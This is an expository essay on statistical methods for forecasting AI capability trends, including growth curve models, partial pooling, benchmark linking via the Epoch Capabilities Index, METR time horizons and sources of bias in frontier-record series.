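# Multilevel Growth Curve and Panel Methods for Forecasting AI Capability Trends

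## The data and the questions: AI developers observed over time

Multilevel growth curve models, panel regressions and cointegration models are statistical methods for estimating trends from repeated measurements of several units. The units may be pupils who sit a reading test every year, countries that report their output every quarter, or firms that publish annual accounts. Similar data exist for companies that build large AI models. OpenAI (the GPT and o-series models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each release new models several times a year, and outside organisations test the models and publish scores. A forecaster can order a company's releases by date and ask how fast their scores are improving and what the next models will score. However, the record is short and untidy, and statisticians developed these methods on better data.

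### Panels, and where the methods come from

A *unit* is whatever someone measures repeatedly, here usually an AI developer. An *occasion* is the date assigned to a measurement, normally the day the developer releases a model. A *panel* is a dataset of several units with several occasions each. It is balanced if every unit has a measurement on every occasion, and unbalanced if the units differ in the number or dates of their measurements. The *trend* is the systematic part of a unit's change over time, excluding the scatter of single measurements. A *growth curve* is the function of time, such as a line or an S-curve, that an analyst fits to describe the trend.

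The early examples came from biology. In 1938 John Wishart analysed the growth rates of bacon pigs in nutrition studies. In 1964 Richard Potthoff and S. N. Roy set out a general growth curve model and illustrated it with dental measurements of 27 children at ages 8, 10, 12 and 14, a balanced panel of 108 numbers. Education researchers applied the same idea to pupils' test scores. Their models are called "multilevel" because measurements are grouped by pupil and pupils are grouped by school. Economists used panels of firms and countries to account for unmeasured differences, such as the quality of a firm's managers, by comparing each firm with its own past. Long national series added another difficulty, since output or prices may drift without ever returning to a fixed line (economists call this a unit root).

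### What there is to measure

Analysts track AI developers' compute, capability and deployment. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Leading developers often don't disclose it, so many figures are estimates by outside groups such as Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models.

*Benchmark capability* is how well a model does on standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Artificial Analysis (2026), which also tests models, keeps a rival index. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually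 50%. Developers also keep their own series. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, over time.

*Deployment* covers revenue, user counts and the share of firms that use AI. Revenue and user counts come largely from developers' own statements and press reports, while surveys measure adoption by country or industry. The unit of observation is therefore the developer for revenue and user counts, and the country or industry for adoption.

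All these records share a weakness that a table of children's measurements does not have. Their scales change, but measuring a trend requires old and new models on the same scale. Artificial Analysis corrected answer keys and re-anchored rating scales in a September 2026 revision. Globaia, a website that charts the best model's score since 2023, switched from the Artificial Analysis index to Epoch's in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index covered only the newest models.

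### Logarithms for growth, logits for scores

Compute grows by multiplication. A quantity with a constant proportional growth rate $r$ follows $x(t)=x_0e^{rt}$, which bends ever more steeply upward, but its logarithm is a straight line:

$$\ln x(t)=\ln x_0+rt.$$

The slope $r$ is the *growth rate*, and the *doubling time* is $\ln 2/r$. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used $2.1\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4 (March 2023) and $3.8\times10^{26}$ to train GPT-4.5 (February 2025), about 18 times as many. The natural logarithm of the number of operations rose by 2.90 in 1.96 years, so $r$ is 1.48 a year and the doubling time is 5.6 months.

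A trend based on two points is fragile, however. If the analyst keeps the same developer and starting model but ends the series at GPT-5 (August 2025), the doubling time becomes 17 months. That figure uses Epoch's estimate of $6.6\times10^{25}$ for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

Benchmark scores have the opposite problem: they cannot pass 100%. If a model scores 50% on some benchmark and its successor a year later scores 80%, a straight line puts the next one at 110%. The *logit* of a score $p$, written as a fraction, is

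$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the logarithm of the odds of success. Odds of 1 to 1 became odds of 4 to 1, so the logit rose from 0 to 1.39. Another year at that pace gives 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1, and a score of 94%. A straight line in logits is an S-curve in percentages.

The S-shape reflects how benchmarks measure models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range. Very weak models all score near the floor, which is 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and very strong ones all score near 100%. The logit cannot recover differences the test did not record, and it is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. Because each benchmark is informative only briefly, Ho and colleagues link many of them on one capability scale, the approach behind the ECI. The ECI has no ceiling, so analysts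 can fit it without a transformation and state its growth rate in points a year.

### The records, developer by developer

The table below lists the models that scored higher on Epoch's ECI than every earlier release. They form a *frontier series*, which starts with GPT-4. Where two record-beating models came out on the same day, only the higher-scoring one appears. The scores come from the edition that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, except for o3-pro's, which comes from Epoch's September edition.

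| Developer | Model | Release date | ECI | Days since developer's previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 392 |
| | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 34 |
| | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 122 |
| | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 120 |
| | o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
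| | GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | 61 |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | 65 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.9 | – |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 112 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 144.9 | – |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 238 |

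Potthoff and Roy's data covered 27 children measured at the same four ages. The data here cover three developers, two of which have only two points each. The gaps between OpenAI's points range from 28 to 392 days. Growth curve models can handle uneven spacing, but they assume that the timing and the gaps carry no hidden information about the scores, which may not hold because developers choose their release dates. Release dates also seem to cluster. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November.

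Some of the steps are tiny. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point, while Epoch's interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 147.4 to 157.3. Epoch counts any increase as a new record and acknowledges that some leads ended because of differences within the margin of error.

The list of records can also change when the index is re-estimated. In the July scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI re-estimated the whole index for an analysis with data from 1 September 2026. In that version, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, so Claude Fable 5 counts as a record. This gives Anthropic a third record, two years after its second. The slope between Anthropic's first and last records rises from about 10 points a year to about 16, although neither model had changed.

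Restricting the table to record-setting models also discards most of the available data. Epoch's September edition has scores for 23 Anthropic models, only a few of which ever led the field. Tracking each developer's own best model over time, or using every release, would give longer series and different slopes.

### Three questions

One question is where a single developer will be in a year. Google's two records are 8.5 points and 238 days apart, a rate of about 13 points a year. A line through two points fits them perfectly, so it leaves no scatter from which to judge the error. Epoch's intervals for the two scores are wide enough that, at their extremes, the slope could be anything from slightly negative to 28 points a year, though both scores are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. Extended to 13 August 2026, Google's line reaches 163. The best Google model in Epoch's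 data up to that day was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157.1. Flash models are Google's smaller ones, so a new flagship might have done better. Still, there is a general reason to expect such a shortfall, because records are a developer's best results and a line through them need not describe its ordinary releases.

A forecast of the best model from any developer is a forecast of a maximum, so it may differ from the forecast for any one company. Suppose three developers each have a forecast of 165 with a standard deviation of 3, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected score of the best of the three is about 0.85 standard deviations higher, at 167.5. The gap shrinks if the errors are shared, for instance because all three developers depend on the same new chips. The frontier series is also more robust than a single developer's series, because one company can stall while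 another takes the lead. Since GPT-4, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

Epoch answers this question by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 record-setters since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the record-setters among non-reasoning models. It reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Globaia reports one later score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model of November 2026. Epoch's line was at about 168 then, and the top of its interval was about 174. However, Globaia is reporting Epoch's scores second-hand, and past scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch re-estimates the index.

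A trend line fitted to scores by date doesn't show why scores rise. It may forecast well as long as the unknown causes keep their pace, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if, say, spending on compute slowed. That requires data on compute, and preferably other inputs, for the same models as the scores. Ho and colleagues combined compute and score data and estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of around six each year. Epoch has compute estimates for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but none for any 2026 record-setter in the table, where they would be most useful. Even with complete figures, the fact that compute and scores have both risen since 2023 would be weak evidence that one caused the other, because many other things have risen too.

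### One line, many lines, or something between

For all these questions the analyst has to decide how much the developers have in common. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of developer $j$'s release number $i$, at date $t_{ij}$. The simplest model gives every developer the same line,

$$y_{ij}=a+b\,t_{ij}+e_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the scatter. It uses all the data to estimate one slope $b$, and it cannot represent a developer that is behind but catching up. It may also represent the industry less than it appears to. Of the 13 records behind Epoch's 14 points a year, ten are OpenAI's.

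The alternative is to fit a separate line for each developer, with its own level $a_j$ and slope $b_j$. From first record to last in the table, OpenAI's slope is about 11 points a year, Google's 13 and Anthropic's 10. OpenAI sped up within that period, gaining about 15 points a year from o1-mini onward. The other two slopes are each based on a single difference, so one more point can change them substantially, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

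Multilevel models compromise through *partial pooling*, which estimates each developer's slope as a weighted average of the slope fitted to its own data and the average slope across all developers. A developer's own slope gets more weight when it has more data and the data scatter less. OpenAI's estimate would stay close to its own slope, while Google's and Anthropic's would move a long way toward the average. The right amount of movement also depends on how much the developers' true slopes differ, which the analyst must estimate from the same panel. Here, that estimate would rest on three slopes, two of which are very uncertain.

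## How capability scores are put on one scale, and which models are counted

A trend in ECI points or time horizons is a line fitted to estimates. Before fitting it, researchers must choose how to turn test results into a score for each model and which models to include. Both choices can change the slope.

### Linking tests that models outgrow

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test covers the period since GPT-4. The table shows how three mathematics tests replaced one another: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (research-level problems). The scores come from an early edition of Epoch AI's ECI, which covered 147 models. A dash means that the edition has no score for that model on that test.

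| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates Llama 2 from GPT-4, but GPT-4 already scores near the maximum, which leaves little room to measure better models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines saturation by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. That spread shrinks toward zero as the models all approach the maximum score.

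Each test overlaps with the next, though. GPT-4 has scores on the first two, and o1-mini and GPT-5 on the last two. Ho and colleagues use such overlaps to put all models and all tests on one scale. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The function $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit, so the logit of the score is $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, which is linear in capability.

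Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring predicted scores closest to the real ones, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A direct comparison between two benchmarks depends on the models tested on both. In Epoch's early edition, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five got 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME. From those scores alone, we couldn't estimate precisely how much harder it is, so the scale also relies on tests of medium difficulty to link the two.

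Epoch now fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%.

The formula is easy to try out on two benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (machine-learning tasks). Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the ARC-AGI prediction is

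$$\sigma\big(0.21\times(150-145.4)\big)=\sigma(0.966)=0.72,$$

or 72%. On WeirdML the same model should score $\sigma(0.368)$, or 59%. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The steeper test discriminates well between models near its difficulty and saturates sooner.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also changes nothing. The data therefore can't determine the scale's origin or unit, and the analyst has to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so that one ECI point is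 a twentieth of the gap between them. In the current version, those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The two scales agree fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' table, so one unit is roughly 24 ECI points. They estimate frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, which is close to Epoch's later figure of 14.

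### A scale in minutes

METR's researchers use the same kind of curve but measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 software and research tasks, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the other 21. A task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.

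Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at a human level of performance. Some tasks belong to large families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. The last step is to fit

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta_m(\ln h_m-\ln t)\big),$$

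where $p$ is the probability that model $m$ completes a task of length $t$. The model succeeds half the time when $t=h_m$, so $h_m$ is its 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta_m$ belongs to the model here, whereas in the ECI it belongs to the benchmark.

Kwa and colleagues report a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, meaning they estimate that it succeeds on half of tasks of that length. They also find that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3's 80% horizon is five times shorter, the slope of its curve must be 0.86, and the curve gives 80% success on 22-minute tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks.

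The scale needs no arbitrary anchor because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, but the result depends on which people are timed. On METR's internal coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gives the doubling time. A later section discusses those doubling times and whether they have shortened.

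### How the scale bends the trend

Two scales show the same shape of trend only if they are linearly related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores have a close linear relation to the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly five ECI points when the index was launched. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that task length grows about sevenfold every year, so a linear trend in ECI is an exponential trend in task length.

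Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That property comes from the assumed S-curve, which the data only partly support. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864). The two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where weak models score on new tests and the best models score on old ones.

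The choice of scale matters even more when one test replaces another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the new scores on the old ones was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. An analyst could therefore use the same six pairs of scores to report that models advance about equally fast on both tests or about twice as fast on the new one. Logits are more defensible because they account for the maximum possible score, but MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options, so no transformation makes the two tests interchangeable.

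Costa's second comparison is between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's task suite, using the seven AI systems that have horizons on both. Regressing the log of the new horizons on the log of the old gives a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a tenfold gap between two models becomes about sixteenfold, and a doubling time of six months becomes about five.

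Seven systems are weak evidence for this stretch. Dropping one at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and the lower end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no stretch. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect only departures of at least about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 common systems. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would flatten the fitted line, so the true stretch could be larger than 1.206. An analyst who combines version 1.0 figures for older models with version 1.1 figures for newer ones may mistake the effect of changing suites for progress.

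Scores change even without a new version, as Claude Fable 5's did, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results for one model can shift another's score. o3 scored about 144 in the early edition and 147.1 in the July 2026 edition, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch fixes its score there. As a result, the estimated rate of progress between the two models, released 113 days apart, fell from about 19 points a year to about 9. Revisions matter less over longer spans, and GPT-4's score changed by only a tenth of a point between the same editions. Forecasts are safer when they take every score from one edition and record which one.

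Precision also declines near the top of the scale. On ARC-AGI's curve, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3 points, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch's statistical model partly compensates by allowing for scores that vary less near the ceiling, but a single score of 98% still leaves 3.6 times as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%. In the July edition, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with an interval that extends 2.8 points down and 8.2 points up, because a model that does well on almost everything might be slightly or much better than the tests can show.

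### One capability or several

The ECI assigns each model one number, which is enough only if models that do well on one test also do well on the others, and they mostly do. Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and found that a single weighted average of the tests captured 90% of the variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, all from Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard. A statistical rule that Zhu chose in advance indicated one underlying factor. When Zhu extracted three, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests share.

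Some of this agreement arises because newer models generally do better than older ones on every test, which makes any two tests correlate across a few years of releases. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop could be due to chance, because the sample is small and the interval for the drop includes zero.

There is also evidence that a single number doesn't capture all the differences in capability between models. Krakauer repeated the analysis period by period on four benchmarks. The leading average captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That last group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the split as suggestive.

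Zhu's prediction test is more convincing. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. On four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores with a variance of 1. The average did better than the three factors under prediction methods that use decision trees, but those methods fitted the data worse. A single index is therefore a good first approximation, but it misses some predictable structure.

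The patterns in benchmark results that a single capability score leaves unexplained may not matter much for an industry-wide trend. They matter more for comparisons between developers, because they seem to vary by company. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. If Epoch added several coding tests to the index, Anthropic's trend line would probably rise relative to Google's without a new model from either company.

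The choice of benchmarks also affects the overall slope. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The middle 95% of the slopes ran from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, so the choice of benchmarks alone can move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction.

### What a series of records leaves out

A frontier series is a *running maximum*, so it never falls, and it omits any release that doesn't set a record. For example, despite the jump in training compute over GPT-4, GPT-4.5 scored 136.5 in Epoch's early edition, four points below o1, which was released ten weeks earlier. The frontier series therefore leaves out GPT-4.5, although it is one of the more informative results about the effect of extra compute.

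The maximum score also rises with the number of models released. Suppose that models' scores scatter around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five models will be 3.5 points above that average on average, and the best of twenty 5.6 points. An industry that went from five releases a year to twenty would therefore raise its best score by about two points without any change in the average. Taking the maximum also favours lucky measurements, since a model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to count as a record.

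A single model can also be tested several times, because many models now run at several levels of reasoning effort. In Epoch's early edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large reasoning budget, a difference equal to almost four months of progress at 14 points a year. When a model has results under several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but older models had fewer settings to choose from.

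Unreleased models are missing from the data, and the release date is a stand-in for the date when a developer reached a capability. If the delay between the two dates is constant, the trend shifts later but its slope is still correct. But if a developer's delay grows from three months to six while it makes two years of progress, that progress appears to take 27 months, and the measured slope is 11% too low. A developer that shortens its delay would appear to progress faster than it did.

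Evaluators don't test every model, which further limits which ones can be counted. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, the 26 with a METR horizon are all closed models. None of the 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has one. A panel of time horizons from that sample would therefore leave out developers that release only open models. The ECI covers open models, but Epoch AI cites some evidence that their developers optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

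Selective reporting is also a concern, since some scores come from developers' own publications. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates based on benchmarks that developers report with estimates based on benchmarks they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that could be due to chance.

An analyst who estimates a developer's typical pace from every release should use one setting where possible and put the small, cheap models in a separate series.

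### Errors that travel from the scores into the trend

Most published trends come from a two-step process. The first step estimates a capability $\hat C_m=C_m+u_m$ for each model, where $u_m$ is the error, and the second fits a line to the estimates as if they were exact. This does little harm when the errors are independent of each other and of the date, because they add scatter around the line, and the ordinary standard error of the slope is calculated from that scatter.

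Models take the same tests, so their errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks of equal human length differ widely in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to pick easy ones, every model's horizon would be too long. Such errors partly cancel when models are compared. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 when the errors are independent, but only 1.9 when they have a correlation of 0.8. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model.

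The shared error does not cancel when it grows with time. Ho and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them. Only the latest models score well enough on these benchmarks for the mistake to raise their estimated capabilities. If it raised them by 3 points relative to models from two years earlier, the slope would be 1.5 points a year too steep. The estimates would still lie close to the line, so the ordinary standard error would not reveal the bias.

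Published intervals for single models don't show which errors are correlated, so they aren't enough to work out the uncertainty in a trend. One remedy is to carry all the uncertainty from estimating the capability scores into the trend fit. METR resamples its task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times to obtain the interval for its doubling time. This captures errors from the choice of tasks, but not the chance variation in which models developers released. Epoch's Bayesian fit would allow something similar, since it produces thousands of complete sets of capability scores, each consistent with the data. An analyst could fit a line to each set, measure the spread of the slopes, and add the usual uncertainty from the scatter around each line.

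Joint estimation goes further and puts the trend inside the measuring model:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mu_{mb})=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b),\qquad C_m=a_j+b_jt_m+e_m.$$

The first equation is the ECI's, with $\mu_{mb}$ as the expected score. In the second, a model from developer $j$, released at date $t_m$, lies near that developer's line, with a deviation $e_m$. Fitting both equations together weights each model by how informative its test results are and carries the uncertainty about benchmark difficulties into the slopes. It would also move a model's score toward its developer's line if the model has few informative results, but would hardly change the score of a model with many.

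Epoch's index assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date, developer or compute, so anyone can use its scores to check whether a trend exists. Joint estimation fits the scores and the trend together, so it has to assume a shape for the trend. If that shape were a straight line and progress suddenly sped up, the fit would pull the scores of the first few models released after the change back toward the old trend until there were enough test results to outweigh it.

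## Multilevel growth curve models

The joint model above gives each developer a line with its own level $a_j$ and slope $b_j$, but nothing connects one developer's line to another's. A multilevel growth curve model connects them by assuming that the levels and slopes of all developers come from one distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution from the whole panel and uses it to correct the line of any developer with little data.

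### The two levels

Level 1 describes the releases of a single developer and level 2 describes how developers differ:

$$y_{ij}=a_j+b_jt_{ij}+e_{ij},$$

$$a_j=a+u_j,\qquad b_j=b+v_j.$$

The error $e_{ij}$ is how far release $i$ lies above or below its developer's line, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$. The average developer has level $a$ and slope $b$. The deviations $u_j$ and $v_j$ are *random effects*, which average zero across developers and usually follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviations are $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$, and their correlation is $\rho$. The model therefore has six unknown parameters ($a$, $b$, $\sigma$, $\tau_a$, $\tau_b$ and $\rho$), however many developers the panel contains.

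A negative $\rho$ means that developers who were behind at time zero are catching up, and a positive $\rho$ means that the leaders are pulling away. The value of $\rho$ depends on which date the analyst chooses as time zero. Suppose that in January 2025 the standard deviation across developers is 4 points for levels and 3 points a year for slopes, and that levels and slopes are uncorrelated. By January 2027, the standard deviation of the levels has grown to 7.2 points, and their correlation with the slopes is 0.83. Analysts who report that stronger developers improve faster should therefore state which date they used as time zero.

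Maximum likelihood finds the six values that make the observed scores most probable. Since the deviations $u_j$ and $v_j$ are unknown, the calculation averages over all their possible values, weighted by probability. Plain maximum likelihood tends to underestimate $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ when there are few developers, because it treats the estimated averages $a$ and $b$ as exact. A variant called restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior distribution for each parameter and obtains thousands of plausible combinations of all six, each with its own set of developer lines. The spread of those lines includes the uncertainty about how much developers differ.

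### How far a slope moves toward the average

Partial pooling follows from these equations. Let $\hat b_j$ be the slope of a line fitted to developer $j$'s scores alone, and let $S_j=\sum_i(t_{ij}-\bar t_j)^2$ measure how widely its release dates are spread around their average $\bar t_j$. The sampling variance of $\hat b_j$ is $\sigma^2/S_j$. If the analyst leaves every developer's level free and pools only the slopes, the pooled slope is

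$$\tilde b_j=w_j\hat b_j+(1-w_j)\,b,\qquad w_j=\frac{\tau_b^2}{\tau_b^2+\sigma^2/S_j}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of the variation in fitted slopes that comes from real differences between developers.

In an invented example, the average slope is 15 points a year, $\tau_b=3$ and $\sigma=2$. One developer has five evenly spaced releases over two years, and its own slope is 13. Its release dates give $S_j=2.5$, so the sampling variance is $4/2.5=1.6$, the weight on its own slope is $9/10.6=0.85$ and its pooled slope is 13.3. Another developer has two releases half a year apart and a slope of 24. With $S_j=0.125$, its sampling variance is 32, the weight is $9/41=0.22$ and the pooled slope is 17.0.

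| Releases | Own slope | Weight | Pooled slope | SD of pooled slope | SD of forecast one year after last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five over two years | 13 | 0.85 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Two, half a year apart | 24 | 0.22 | 17.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| One | – | 0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The forecast column is for the score of a single new release, so it includes that release's own scatter of 2 points. Pooling barely matters for the established developer, but for the developer with two releases, the forecast's standard deviation would be 7.5 points without pooling instead of 4.1.

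The last two rows have the same forecast error because the earlier of two closely spaced releases adds almost no information about future scores. The 12-point jump between them suggests fast progress, but it also suggests that the later score was high by chance, and these two effects on the forecast almost cancel. The pooled forecast is 15.2 points above the last score, compared with 15 for a developer with a single release. Extrapolating the developer's own line would have added 24 points.

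A new developer has no previous score, so the forecast for its first release is the population average at that date, and the spread of developers' levels adds to the error. If that spread is 6 points, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. All these figures treat the population values as known, so real intervals should be wider.

### Curves with a ceiling

A line suits the ECI, but for scores in percent the analyst can replace it with a logistic or a Gompertz curve:

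$$y=\frac{L_j}{1+e^{-k_j(t-m_j)}},\qquad y=L_j\,e^{-e^{-k_j(t-m_j)}}.$$

The logistic and Gompertz curves both have a ceiling $L_j$, a rate $k_j$ and a date of fastest growth $m_j$. The logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then levels off more gradually than the logistic. In a *nonlinear mixed-effects model*, some or all of these parameters have random effects that let them vary between units, as the level and slope did in the linear model.

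The units can also be benchmarks. Krakauer fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the record scores on each benchmark separately, and chose among them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Separate fits are risky for a new benchmark, because the lower part of an S-curve contains little information about its ceiling. For example, two logistic curves could both have a rate of 2 a year, one with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at 3 years, and the other with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at 2.65 years. After two years they would stand at 12% and 11%, a difference that ordinary scatter would hide, but after four years they would stand at 88% and 47%. Partial pooling would use the ceilings of older benchmarks to judge which curve is more plausible. It can't settle whether capability follows an S-curve at all, a disputed question that a later section tests on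 unseen data.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a similar fit that uses working time instead of calendar time. The data are five AI models' scores on 51 long tasks after 2 to 12 hours of work, and they are complete for 252 pairs of task and model. For each pair, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the scores at two and four hours and predicted the later scores. Two points can't determine such a curve, so they used the typical slope for the task's category as a prior and penalised departures from it. For 53 pairs, no S-curve with the typical slope could pass through both early scores. The penalised fit still produced forecasts for these pairs, but they depend heavily on the category.

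### Several benchmarks, and errors that last

An analyst who works with the original test results can model them without first computing an index. If $y_{mb}$ is the logit of the score of AI model $m$, from developer $j$, on benchmark $b$, a simple version is

$$y_{mb}=a_j+b_jt_m+w_m+d_b+g_{jb}+e_{mb}.$$

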